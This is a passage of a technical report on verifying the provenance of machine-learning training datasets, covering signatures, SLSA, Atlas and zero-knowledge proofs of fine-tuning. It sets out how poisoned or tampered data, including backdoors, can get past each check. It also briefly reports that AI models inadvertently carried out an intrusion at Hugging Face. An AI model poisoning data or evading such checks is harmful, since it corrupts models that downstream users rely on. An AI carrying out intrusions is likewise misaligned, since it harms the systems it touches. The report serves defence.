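Both datasets tested are tiny by current standards. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take up about 154 megabytes once decoded, so a 10-terabyte dataset is about 65,000 times larger. Loading the data already took up to 84% of the total time in these tests, which suggests storage speed would be the main limit at that scale. Sentry also runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, and storing a digest for each record made the datasets 5% to 6.5% larger.

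### Why the host's word is not enough

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intrusion in July 2026 began with a malicious dataset, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with public datasets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later reported that OpenAI models had inadvertently carried out the intrusion.

Hugging Face's finding is reassuring, but anyone using an unsigned dataset had to take the company's word for it. If the publisher had signed the files with a key stored outside Hugging Face, each user could have checked them independently, even if the intruders had altered Hugging Face's records.

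A signature made by the host gives less protection than one made by the author. In the Kaggle experiment, the hub confirms each author's identity to Sigstore and then signs on the author's behalf. This is convenient, and most authors probably wouldn't sign otherwise. But an intruder who controlled the hub could obtain valid signatures in any author's name, and only authors who watched the public log would notice. A "Signed" badge on a web page is weaker still, since an intruder who controls the page can fake it. Users can download the signature and verify it themselves instead of relying on the badge.

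As *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) points out, a publisher can also lie in the description that accompanies a model on a hub, and a signature wouldn't prevent that.

### Stolen credentials

An intruder with a stolen access token, which works like a password for software, can replace a dataset without breaking into the host. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the company Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

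Most of these give access to databases, cloud accounts and other services unrelated to publishing datasets. But 237 were tokens that could write to Hugging Face, and 70 gave administrator rights over an organisation there. Anyone who downloaded the right dataset could have found such a token and used it to change whatever its owner could change. A separate signing key would protect users, because the thief could replace the files but not produce a matching signature.

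Some stolen tokens would defeat the signature too. Ayrey counts 130 GitHub tokens that can be used to rewrite automated jobs. If a publisher signs datasets through such a job, a thief could change the job to sign other files. The signature would carry the identity users expect, so their software would accept it.

A publisher who discovers a theft first has to cancel the stolen token or change the password so that the thief can't sign anything else. Hugging Face cancelled and replaced the affected credentials after the intrusion there. Files the thief has already signed are harder to deal with, because their signatures still match the expected identity and Sigstore deliberately keeps signatures valid after the certificate expires. The publisher has to announce the digests of the bad files separately, and users have to check that list before they train.

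If a publisher's signing key is stolen, the authority that issued its long-lived certificate can revoke the certificate. Revocation casts doubt on everything the publisher signed with that key, including datasets signed years before the theft, because a thief can put any date on a signature that isn't logged. Dated log entries let users keep the signatures logged before the theft and reject the later ones.

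Old versions cause a similar problem. Suppose a publisher finds poisoned data in version 1 of a dataset and releases a clean version 2. The signature on version 1 still verifies, so a dishonest host could offer version 1 as the latest release. To catch this, users need to know from another source which version is current.

### Look-alike publishers

Anyone can create an account with a name that resembles a well-known publisher's and sign files under it. The signature will be valid because the files do come from that account. Sigstore's tool requires users to enter the identity they expect, and it rejects signatures from any other identity. This check doesn't protect users who copy the identity from the impostor's page.

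According to OpenSSF's account of the Kaggle experiment, signing removes the guesswork over whether a model came from "Meta" or from a spoofed account. This works only if the hub controls who may sign for an organisation and users notice which organisation signed. A hub could help by verifying large publishers and displaying their names prominently, but small dataset publishers are often unknown to their users anyway.

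The signing tool could itself be fake. Users install it from a public package site where anyone can upload a package under a similar name, so NVIDIA recommends comparing the tool's SHA-256 digest with the expected one before using it.

### Ageing algorithms

People may still use a dataset ten years after its publisher signed it, so the signature has to stay secure for that long. Most Sigstore signatures use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge them. An attacker could then poison an old dataset and attach a signature that appeared to come from the original publisher.

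Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that NIST has standardised to protect against quantum computers. They didn't name the affected algorithms, so dataset publishers can't tell from the statement whether their signatures are at risk. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

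Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies had backed a US government call to move to those standards faster. The companies include Google and Microsoft, which provide logins for Sigstore.

According to *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, Sigstore's designers deliberately fixed ECDSA and SHA-256 into most of the system, which made it hard to change algorithms. Trail of Bits has since made the choice of algorithm configurable in Sigstore's certificate authority and log. It has also written Go implementations of two quantum-resistant signature methods, ML-DSA and LMS. The model-signing tool is written in Python, and its October 2025 documentation lists only elliptic-curve keys for signing with hardware devices.

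As long as SHA-256 remains secure, a publisher can quickly move an existing dataset to a new signature method by signing the old manifest with a new key, without hashing 10 terabytes again. The publisher should do this before anyone can forge the old signatures, because afterwards a forged manifest would be indistinguishable from the original. A weakness in the hash function would take more work to fix, since the publisher would have to find a trustworthy copy of every file and hash it again.

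### What the 2025 and 2026 government guidance asks for

The six security agencies had already recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training data in May 2025. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) applies the recommendation to every stage that changes a model, including fine-tuning and learning from human feedback. It also recommends that publishers have trusted certificate authorities confirm who made each signature.

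Much of the guidance covers what users should do after downloading a dataset. They should sign it when it arrives and keep it in a signed, append-only database. If they permanently crop or resize a picture, they should store the result as a new entry and record the change. Before each training run, they should verify the database's certificate, and if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database. These steps would expose an insider who altered the files between download and training. The agencies accept that users may sometimes have to delete old material, which conflicts with keeping an append-only record.

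The agencies also encourage users to demand a formal certificate from dataset and model providers that their products contain no known compromised data. Because this covers only known problems, a provider who has never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign it. The agencies would therefore also like providers to publish evidence that their filters work. They advise organisations that can't do their own checks to avoid web-crawled data until there are better ways to establish trust.

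In March 2026, agencies from eight countries published NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. They ask organisations to obtain a *bill of materials*, an inventory of a system's components that includes its models and datasets, and to plan how to respond to supply chain incidents. They also advise users to keep outside data on isolated machines and scan it for poisoning before moving it to their main systems. For higher-risk uses, they suggest training several models on different datasets or subsets and comparing their answers. If one model behaves differently from the rest, its data may be the reason.

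The agencies also recommend digests and signatures, but caution that these cover only changes made after publication. In their words, this "only verifies integrity against the source". They expect more from records of every change since a dataset's creation, which they describe as still in development. SLSA's build records are one attempt to provide part of that history.

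## SLSA: a provenance record for how a dataset was built

A SLSA provenance record describes a build, which is SLSA's term for one run of a process that turns input files into output files. The record identifies the inputs, the settings, the platform that ran the build and the output. The specification is mainly about software, but it allows the output to be any fixed piece of data, so merging or filtering a dataset also counts as a build.

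The current version of SLSA, 1.2, came out in November (SLSA, 2025). It groups its requirements into *tracks*, each of which covers one part of the supply chain and has its own rising levels. The Build track covers the build run. The Source track, new in 1.2, covers how people write and change the material that goes into a build.

### The Build and Source levels

| Level | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
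|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A provenance record, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| Build 2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the record | Changes to the file or the record after the build |
| Build 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |
| Source 1 | Version control | Confusion over which version someone used |
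| Source 2 | A permanent history, with a record of who made each change | Rewriting the history to hide a change, or moving a version label to different content |
| Source 3 | Automatic enforcement of the project's own rules | Skipping a required check |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | One person slipping in a malicious change |

Build Level 1 does not protect against false records, because anyone can write an unsigned one. At Level 2, a forger has to attack the platform. According to SLSA, this may be easy, and the level mainly deters people who could lose their jobs or be prosecuted. Level 3 addresses attacks from inside the platform's machines. Suppose a build service keeps a shared copy of a popular dataset to save download time. Without isolation, one customer's job could poison that copy. Every later job would then use the poisoned copy, but its record would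 list the original. Level 3 still assumes that the platform's administrators are honest.

At Level 2, the list of inputs may come from the customer's own build process, so a dishonest employee could omit a dataset or give a false digest for it. At Level 3, the platform must generate or check every entry itself, though the list may still be incomplete.

The Source levels can apply to a file of labels or written answers as easily as to program code. They cover only changes made after a project adopts them, so a team that imports 40,000 old labels and then starts requiring two-person review gets no assurance about the old labels.

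### Drafts since version 1.2

SLSA's *Tracks*, a working draft, adds two tracks, neither of them for datasets. The Build Environment track would detect tampering with the machines that run builds. The Dependency track would record how an organisation takes in software from outside.

SLSA's *Dependency Track* comes closest to what dataset users need. It concerns software, but its record format could describe any file that has a digest. An organisation would bring in outside files through one gateway, which would write a record for each. In the draft format, the record gives the file's origin, name, version and digest, and can include the results of signature checks and admission rules. A dataset's record might show that the publisher supplied no signature and that a deny-list check returned "allow".

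The draft has three levels: at Level 1 the gateway lists everything it admits, at Level 2 it checks and signs, and at Level 3 it cannot be bypassed. Level 3 also keeps the signing key away from any code that arrives with a file. Dataset users need that precaution too, since the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset.

The draft is inconsistent about deny-lists. In its summary table, Level 3 includes screening every file against a deny-list, but the detailed requirements let operators choose their own rules as long as they record them. A file can also reach Level 3 without any provenance from its publisher if the gateway records that none was available.

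### A record for a fine-tuning set

Suppose a company wants a language model to answer questions about household repairs. It prepares a fine-tuning set, a collection of example questions and answers for further training of an existing model, from three inputs:

- public dataset A, with 40,000 questions and answers
- public dataset B, with another 20,000
- 5,000 answers written by tradespeople the company has hired

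A program on a hosted build service merges the three, removes duplicates and very long answers, shuffles the rest and writes a single file. The provenance record for that file might look like this, with the digests shortened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | repairs-v1.jsonl, SHA-256 digest 7d1c… |
| Build type | "Merge and filter, version 1", with the address of a page that explains the process and its settings |
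| External parameters | Repository: the company's "tuning-recipes"; version: release 1.0; settings file: merge.yaml |
| Internal parameters (optional) | The standard machine image the service used |
| Resolved dependencies | The repository at revision 3fa9…; dataset A, digest 81b0…; dataset B, digest c25e…; the written answers, digest 0e77… |
| Builder identity | An address that identifies the build service |
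| Run details (optional) | Run number, starting time and finishing time |
| By-products (optional) | A log of the records the program removed |

The build type tells a reader how to interpret the other entries, because "version" or "settings file" could mean different things in different processes.

Whoever starts the build chooses the external parameters. SLSA treats these as untrusted, so users have to check them. Internal parameters come from the platform, which users have already decided to trust. SLSA advises publishers to keep the external parameters few and simple. Here the company puts the length limit, the shuffling seed and the dataset addresses in merge.yaml, which is stored in the same repository as the merge program. A user who confirms the repository and release doesn't have to check each setting separately.

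The resolved dependencies are the files the build used. The settings might specify "the latest release of dataset B", and the dependency entry records exactly which file the build fetched. The builder identity covers everything a user must trust for the record to be accurate, including the service's software, machines and staff.

### Checking the record

Before checking anything, the user makes a list of trusted build services, with the signing key of each and the highest level the user trusts it to provide. The checks then run in this order:

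1. Verify the signature on the record with a key from the list.
2. Hash the downloaded file and compare the result with the subject digest.
3. Confirm that the record is a SLSA provenance record and not some other statement signed with the same key.
4. Look up the key and the builder identity together to find the Build level.
5. Compare the builder, repository, build type and external parameters with the expected values, and reject the file if any parameter is unfamiliar.
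6. Optionally, check the dependencies, including any provenance records of their own.

A service may advertise Level 3, but if the user's list trusts it only to Level 2, the fourth check returns Level 2.

The fifth check needs a source of expected values. The company could publish them through a channel that an attacker can't easily alter, or users could accept the first release as it stands and look for unexplained differences in later ones. The second method is weak for a dataset with only one release, since there is no earlier record to compare it with.

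### Which changes the checks catch

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| An intruder edits an answer in the finished file | Check 2 fails |
| The intruder also puts the new digest in the record | Check 1 fails |
| An attacker uses the same build service with their own copy of the repository, and adds a poisoned dataset | Check 5 fails |
| An intruder replaces dataset B on its hosting site before the build | Checks 1 to 5 pass; check 6 fails if the user has the original digest |
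| The publisher of dataset B included poisoned answers from the start | All checks pass |
| One of the hired tradespeople writes poisoned answers | All checks pass |

If an intruder replaces dataset B with a poisoned file, the build service downloads that file, computes its digest and records it accurately. Only someone who knows the expected digest can tell from the record that the file was replaced. The company can keep the poisoned file out of the merge by putting the expected digests in merge.yaml and having the merge program stop if a download doesn't match. An attacker would then have to change merge.yaml too, and at Source Level 4 a second person would have to approve the edit.

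Those digests don't help if the publisher or a hired writer supplied the poison. But after someone discovers the poison, searching such records for the digest c25e… would find the fine-tuning sets made from that copy of dataset B.

The search will miss any set whose record leaves out dataset B. Even at Build Level 3, SLSA requires only that platforms make their best effort to list dependencies. If the merge program downloaded an extra file of answers while running, the record might not include it. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) notes that the dependency information in ordinary build systems is often wrong, and raises the same concern about machine-learning pipelines.

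### The lettered threats applied to datasets

SLSA labels the points where someone can attack a software supply chain with the letters A to I. OpenSSF has described a similar diagram for machine-learning models, with datasets as one of the inputs. The same letters can also describe attacks on a dataset itself:

| Threat | Dataset equivalent | SLSA's response |
|---|---|---|
| A: Producer | The publisher deliberately releases poisoned data | None directly |
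| B: Changes to the source | An annotator submits false labels | Two-person review at Source Level 4 |
| C: Source management | An administrator of the site that stores the labels alters them | Users decide whether to trust the site |
| D: Build parameters | Someone loosens a filter so that poisoned records stay in | Users compare the parameters with expected values |
| E: Build process | Another job on the same machine swaps an input | Isolation at Build Level 3 |
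| F: Publication | A thief uploads a different file with a stolen token | Users require a matching signed record |
| G: Distribution | A download site serves an altered copy | Users check the record themselves |
| H: Selection | A user downloads a dataset with a look-alike name | None for look-alike names |
| I: Usage | A developer trains on harmful examples meant only for testing | None |

SLSA fits datasets best for threats D to G, where the task is to show that a known process produced a known file. Attacks of this kind have caused serious harm in software. In the SolarWinds attack, for example, intruders compromised the company's build platform and inserted malicious behaviour into each build (threat E).

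In SLSA, Carlini and colleagues' attacks on Wikipedia and on expired domains are threats from dependencies and have no letter of their own. A Wikipedia snapshot is a dependency of the dataset that includes it. When a user downloads the pictures in LAION-400M, each picture is a dependency of the user's own build. SLSA handles a dependency by applying the letters A to I to it again, which means asking who controls it, who reviews changes to it and how it reaches the user. Those questions may have answers for a software library but usually don't for a hobbyist's web page. Version 1.2 doesn't explicitly address threats from dependencies.

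### Crawls, annotators and filtering models

Nobody can repeat a crawl of the live web and get the same result, so users have to take the crawler operator's word for what the pages contained. This doesn't disqualify a crawl from any SLSA level, because SLSA treats repeatable builds as one way to gain confidence in a record and doesn't require them.

The list of dependencies is also a problem, because a full record for LAION-400M would need 408 million entries, or about 61 gigabytes at 150 bytes each. Splitting the work into two builds is more practical. The first build runs the crawler and saves everything it downloads, with a manifest or Merkle tree covering the files. The second filters the saved files and needs only one dependency entry for the whole collection. Anyone with the saved files can then repeat the filtering, though not the crawl. This works only if the publisher keeps the files,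 and the files downloaded for LAION-400M did not survive.

Human labelling has no builder in the usual sense. A build platform can record which program ran and which files it read, but not why an annotator chose "speed limit" for a stop sign. The labels fit better under SLSA's definition of *source*, which is material that people wrote or reviewed directly. SLSA starts tracing an artifact's history from its source. A labelling website could sign a record of which account submitted each label and when. That would make later changes to the labels detectable, but it wouldn't show whether the annotator looked at the picture or pasted in an answer from a chatbot.

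Filtering raises a different problem when a language model decides which records to keep, because the model may score the same answer differently on two runs. If the model runs on another company's servers, the builder may have no digest for it, and the company may update the model under the same name. Build Level 3 doesn't prohibit calls to such an outside service. Here too the publisher can separate the steps, by saving the model's scores in a file and having a second build remove every record below a fixed score. Outsiders could then check that the publisher applied the scores correctly, but not that the model gave those scores.

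### Two-person review of labels

Software projects often use review to stop one person from changing the code alone. Source Level 4 requires this review. A dataset publisher could apply it by storing labels in a version-controlled file and reviewing each batch of new or corrected labels as a proposed change.

Under SLSA, either one trusted person proposes a change and another approves it, or two trusted people review a change from someone else. A staff member's labels therefore need one reviewer, but a temporary worker's need two, unless the publisher has authorised that worker to approve changes. If each reviewer spent two minutes per answer, two reviewers would need about 333 hours in total for the 5,000 repair answers. Checking a sample would take less time but wouldn't meet the requirement that two people agree to every change.

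The reviewers also need to see what they are approving. If the screen shows only that the label for picture 412 has changed from "stop" to "speed limit", they can't tell whether the change is a correction or an attack. SLSA requires review software to present a change clearly and recommends displaying images, so a labelling tool should show the picture beside the old and new labels. If the annotator edits a label after approval, the approval lapses and the reviewers have to review the batch again. Otherwise an attacker could submit a harmless batch, wait for approval and then substitute a poisoned one.

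Projects can add their own rules from Source Level 3 upwards. SLSA gives the example of expert review, in which someone who knows the relevant area approves each change. The repairs company could require an electrician to approve every answer about wiring, then publish evidence that it had enforced the rule.

One person who controls two accounts could approve their own labels, so the publisher has to make sure that the reviewers are different people. That may be harder with many remote workers than with a small software team. According to its specification, SLSA also doesn't stop two trusted people from colluding, a reviewer from approving changes without reading them, or an attacker from disguising a bad change as a good one. Reviewers are therefore likely to miss clean-label poison.

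At Source Level 2 and above, a publisher may erase material from the history only for legal or privacy reasons. Poisoned labels would therefore normally stay in the old versions, where investigators can study them but careless users can still download them.

### Whether SLSA needs a machine-learning extension

In 2023 Google argued that the existing SLSA levels should apply to models without special additions, because training turns input data into output data, just as a build does, and the training data is a dependency like any other. Google released experimental tools that produced SLSA records for smaller models, which can train on ordinary build services without GPUs. But it also said that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models as dependencies, and expected most of that work to benefit conventional software as well.

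Later writers report that the gap remains. According to *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), SLSA and Sigstore "largely overlook" where data came from and how models change over time. Participants at a September 2025 industry meeting discussed extending SLSA's concepts to record the sources and digests of training data (*S3C2 Summit 2025-09*, 2026). Sun and Evans (2026), security researchers at Dell, wrote in the abstract of an October talk that AI models remain outside frameworks such as SLSA. Their solution combines SLSA with existing tools for tracking data and checking machines, without adding a new track. *Atlas* (2025) also uses existing tools to link records across the steps from raw data to a model.

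The repairs example supports Google's view of the format, because the existing dependency entries had room for a dataset's address and digest without any new fields. The critics have a stronger case about SLSA's requirements, since a publisher can reach Build Level 3 with an incomplete list of inputs.

The first draft of SLSA was stricter. Its highest level required builders to list every dependency, fix the exact version of each and allow no unlisted ones. According to SLSA, these rules may return in a future Build Level 4. They would probably help dataset users more than a special machine-learning field, and would also help software users, as Google predicted. Labelling would still need something extra, such as a standard record of annotators' instructions and how many people checked each label.

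An extension couldn't remove one difference between software and data. Software provenance leads from a program, which is hard to read, back to source code that people can analyse. SLSA relies on this when it advises users to trust code instead of the people who upload it. A dataset's provenance leads back to more data. A reviewer can read all 20,000 answers in dataset B and still miss the poison, because each answer may look normal by itself.

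### What SLSA leaves out

SLSA states that it doesn't cover malicious producers. Its controls do more to protect an honest publisher from a dishonest employee. A publisher who wants to distribute poisoned data can run the merge on a Level 3 platform and receive a valid Level 3 record. That record may not lead to a real person, because SLSA allows contributors to use pseudonyms. SLSA suggests judging producers by other evidence, such as an active user community or a reputation they would not want to lose.

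SLSA also doesn't cover the quality of code, which for a dataset corresponds to the quality of its content. A Level 3 dataset may be full of wrong answers or poisoned data. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) similarly warns against treating a signed SLSA record as automatic proof that an AI system is safe.

The third exclusion is the trustworthiness of dependencies. A SLSA level describes one build, so the repairs set could reach Build Level 3 even if datasets A and B had no provenance at all. The rule exists so that publishers don't have to wait for everyone earlier in the supply chain to reach the same level first.

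The rule is a bigger problem for data than the practical reason for it suggests, because merging three datasets is simple and most of the risk lies in what they contain, which the level doesn't cover. SLSA's partial remedy is a signed summary from someone who has already checked the records. The summary can count the dependencies at each level, so it might show that the Level 3 repairs set contains two datasets at Level 0.

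A user who wants more assurance has to find a provenance record for each input, then for each of that input's inputs, and so on. According to SLSA, this isn't achievable for most open-source software, because most projects don't yet publish the records. Dataset publishers are further behind, and few of them even sign their files.

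## Atlas: signed records for every step from raw data to model

Atlas is a design for making a signed record of every step between raw data and a finished model, and linking the records so that a user can trace the model back to its data. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller of Intel Labs published it in 2025. While a SLSA record describes a single build, Atlas also covers training, evaluation and deployment. It uses special hardware to make it harder for the company running a step to lie about it.

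### The parties and their records

Many companies that make datasets or models rent a cloud provider's computers to process them, then distribute the results through a hub such as Hugging Face. *Atlas* treats the company, the provider and the hub as possible attackers. The provider might poison the data while filtering it, the hub might attach the wrong signature to a file, and the company might leave a dataset off its list of inputs. *Atlas* trusts the operator of a transparency log and the verifiers, who may be users, model vendors or regulators.

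A program called the attestation client runs alongside each step on the provider's machines. It hashes every input and output file, notes the operations and settings, and signs a record when the step ends. The step runs in a *trusted execution environment*, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine so that even the provider's administrators can't read or alter what happens there. Atlas uses Intel's TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine. The processor also hashes the software as it loads and signs the result, so a provider who swaps the filter program for an altered one can't hide the change.

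The record for one step has this form:

record = Sign_K(*D*_in, *D*_out, *S*, *L*)

*D*_in and *D*_out are the digests of the inputs and outputs, and *S* describes the software and the machine. *L* contains a hash of the earlier record for each input that passed its checks. *K* is a key generated inside the protected area. Suppose the repairs company merges its data, filters it and trains a model as three separate steps:

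| Step | Inputs | Output | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Dataset A, 81b0…; dataset B, c25e…; written answers, 0e77… | merged.jsonl, 2f4a… | None |
| Filter | merged.jsonl, 2f4a… | repairs-v1.jsonl, 7d1c… | Hash of the merge record |
| Train | repairs-v1.jsonl, 7d1c…; base model, e6b3… | Repairs model, 58d9… | Hash of the filter record |

The chain starts at the merge because nobody made Atlas records for the public datasets or the tradespeople's work. If someone later edits the merge record, its hash changes and no longer matches the link in the filter record. The client sends all the records to the transparency log, which also holds the expected digests of files and software.

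### What happens if someone deletes an answer

Before a step takes in a file, the client asks a verification service to check it. The service does the following:

1. It checks that the expected parties signed the records and that the file's digest matches the expected one.
2. It checks the hardware evidence to confirm that the expected software ran on the expected system.
3. It follows the links back through earlier records, as far as the verifier's policy requires.

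Suppose the filter keeps 60,000 answers, one of which tells readers to switch off the power before opening a socket. After the filter finishes, an employee of the cloud provider deletes that answer. The training step's client hashes the shortened file and gets 94ea… instead of 7d1c…, so check 1 fails before training begins.

The employee could write a new filter record that lists 94ea… as the output, but check 1 would fail again because the record can't be signed correctly without the key from the protected area. If the employee ran an altered filter inside a genuine protected area, the signature would be valid, but check 2 would fail because the altered program would have a different hash. If the employee removed the filter record, check 3 could not follow the file back to the merge, and anyone who had saved an earlier root of the log could show that an entry was missing.

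A deletion made slightly later would succeed. Large datasets often don't fit in memory, so training software reads records from disk as it needs them. Atlas hashes the whole file beforehand, which leaves time to delete the answer between the check and the moment the training program reads it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, point out this gap and close it by hashing each record as the program reads it. They multiply the results together:

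*M* = *h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ ‖ *n*) mod *q*

Here *dᵢ* is a record, *i* is its position in the dataset and *q* is a large prime number. As with the sums in Sentry, the order in which records are read doesn't affect the product. The position numbers reveal whether someone supplied a different record from the one the program requested. If the safety answer is missing, its factor is missing too, so the product is wrong. The verifier sees this only after training, when the hardware signs the result.

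### Tests and overhead

The Atlas researchers built a prototype on Kubeflow, an open-source system for running machine-learning pipelines, and extended Sigstore's log to store the records. They fine-tuned BERT and a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. They trained the reranker on Intel processors, using two base models, including Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters.

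The security measures added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly for writing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and reusing saved results cut it by up to half. The researchers call these measurements preliminary. They don't report dataset sizes, and they argue that the design resists attacks but didn't test any on the prototype. The prototype also runs the verification service inside the client software on the provider's side. A real deployment would need to separate the two, because the provider may be the attacker.

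A larger gap is that Atlas has no hardware evidence of what a GPU did, even though most training runs on GPUs. Chantasantitam and colleagues added this evidence using NVIDIA's H100, a GPU with its own protected mode. When they fine-tuned three language models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters on 52,000 examples, their checks added at most 2.3% overhead.

The checks slowed simple data processing much more than fine-tuning. Computing statistics over BookCorpus, a collection of text from novels, took 577 minutes with the checks and 332 without. Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the step, while fine-tuning on a record takes 200 to 380 milliseconds and computing its statistics takes only 4. If the dataset fits in protected memory, the software can hash it once on loading, which adds less than 0.5% overhead. A publisher whose dataset is too large for this would therefore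 see the greatest relative slowdown in the data steps, where poisoned data is most likely to enter.

Large training runs use many GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that in servers with these GPUs, the protection also covers the connections between them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) still describes training large models entirely inside protected hardware as impractical. It proposes training outside, saving hashes of the model's state at regular points, and later repeating a random sample of the work inside a protected area. Sampling is better at catching widespread cheating than a single change. If the provider altered one of 1,000 blocks of work and the client repeated 100 blocks, the client would have a 10% chance of finding the change.

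### Earlier manifests from Microsoft and C2PA

Signed records for datasets predate Atlas. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, a 2021 paper by Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane, proposed VAMP, a system adapted from one for authenticating news photographs and video. A dataset's creator signs a manifest containing hashes of the data and labels, and the training software checks both against the hashes before using them. Manifests can also link to other manifests, so users can trace a fine-tuned model back to the original model and the datasets.

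VAMP can also check data during training, using a hash for each batch of examples. But developers usually find the best batch size by trial and error, so the publisher would have to supply hashes for every size they might try. Hashing each record separately, as Sentry and the H100 system do, avoids this problem.

Stokes and colleagues chose cryptography because statistical poison detectors miss some attacks and flag some clean data. They write that once the hashes authenticate the data, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured". This is true for the attacks they describe, in which an insider or someone on the network alters data after its creator has signed it. Authentication doesn't help if the creator signed poisoned data, so the method prevents fewer attacks than their title implies.

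They offered their requirements to C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which publishes a standard for recording the source and editing history of media. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites their work and applies the standard to datasets, where each input is an "ingredient". A dataset split across many files gets a top-level manifest listing every file as an ingredient, and pictures in it can carry their own manifests. Text and binary data files can't hold a manifest, so the publisher stores it in a separate file. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset.

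C2PA also suggests separate records for the training, test and evaluation data, because an attacker can poison a model by changing the split or order of the data. But the guidance makes training data optional in a model's manifest, so a publisher could list two of three datasets and still follow the format. Atlas uses C2PA's format for its records. Its contribution is to create them automatically while each step runs, with hardware evidence of which program ran, instead of relying on the publisher to write them afterwards.

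### Atlas in practice

Melara (2025), in *Building Trust in ML*, presented Atlas at an open-source conference that June. Intel Labs has turned part of the design into a free command-line tool. Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI* lists support for OpenSSF's model-signing format and for storing records in Sigstore's log, and the tool can also write SLSA build records. Atlas builds on OpenSSF's work but is an Intel Labs project, and Intel Labs warns in the documentation that the code is unstable and unsuitable for production.

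The tool does not require protected hardware. An example in Intel Labs' *SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) Implementation* signs a record with an ordinary key file and leaves TDX off. Anyone with that file could sign a false record, so a user needs to know whether a particular Atlas record includes hardware evidence.

### Proving that a model learned from the declared data

A *zero-knowledge proof* is mathematical evidence that someone carried out a computation correctly, which reveals nothing about the private inputs. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply it to training, so that a verifier doesn't have to trust the trainer's hardware. Their method has five stages:

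1. Before training, the trainer publishes digests of the starting model and the training rules, and the root of a Merkle tree of the dataset. Each leaf is a hash of one example together with its source, licence and preparation method.
2. Software selects the examples for each training step. In public mode, the trainer publishes the random seed, so anyone can work out which examples each step should use. In private mode, the choices stay secret, and the trainer proves only that the examples belong to the tree.
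3. For every step, the trainer proves that the new weights follow from the old ones and the selected examples.
4. The trainer combines these proofs into a single proof covering the whole run.
5. The verifier checks that proof against the digests and the root from stage 1.

In its simplest form, the calculation in stage 3 is

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *η*ₜ*g*ₜ

where *θ*ₜ stands for the weights at step *t*, *g*ₜ for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and *η*ₜ for the size of the adjustment. Each proof contains digests of the weights before and after its step, so the trainer can't skip one. If someone deletes the safety answer after the trainer publishes the root, public mode will still require it at some step, and the trainer won't be able to produce a valid proof without it.

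When the researchers changed the learning rate and another setting partway through training, the proofs failed immediately. The method can also enforce limits on the mix of data, such as a maximum of 5% medical examples. A company could set a similar limit on an unfamiliar source, although a 5% limit on a dataset of 60,000 answers would still allow 3,000 from that source.

Akgül and colleagues keep the proofs manageable by using LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The size of these matrices depends on a setting called the rank. The proofs also need simplified arithmetic, which made the models 2% to 3% worse on perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text.

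They don't name the model they fine-tuned or give its size, which makes their costs hard to interpret. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, do give sizes for a similar method:

| | Akgül and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Not stated | 3 to 13 billion parameters |
| Examples in each step | 64 | 1 |
| Time to prove one step | 16.8 seconds at rank 8; 31.2 seconds at rank 16 | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds to commit to the values used |
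| Time to verify | 0.18 seconds for the whole run | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds for one step |
| Hardware for proving | Server with up to four 80-gigabyte GPUs | One 80-gigabyte GPU |

Akgül and colleagues' final proof takes up 4.1 megabytes, so it is easy to check but hard to produce. Proving 10,000 steps one after another, at 16.8 seconds each, would take about 47 hours. At Liao and colleagues' rate for their smallest model, one pass through the 60,000 repair answers would take about 193 days on a single GPU.

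The two methods differ by a factor of about 1,000 per example. Using four GPUs instead of one explains little of that difference. Akgül and colleagues may have used a much smaller model, so their figures don't yet show that the method is practical for a model with billions of parameters.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques. Instead, they prove how well the finished model performs on texts that an auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, regardless of how long it was trained. But the proof doesn't show which data the trainer used. It is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor, since the auditor's texts probably won't contain the trigger.

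### A gate that requires evidence

Records and proofs only protect people if users check them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a short paper from the University of Glasgow, proposes an automatic gate in front of an organisation's training and deployment systems. Every dataset or model must pass through the gate with signed claims about its origins. For a model, these include the digests of its training datasets, the rules for selecting examples, the code and the main settings.

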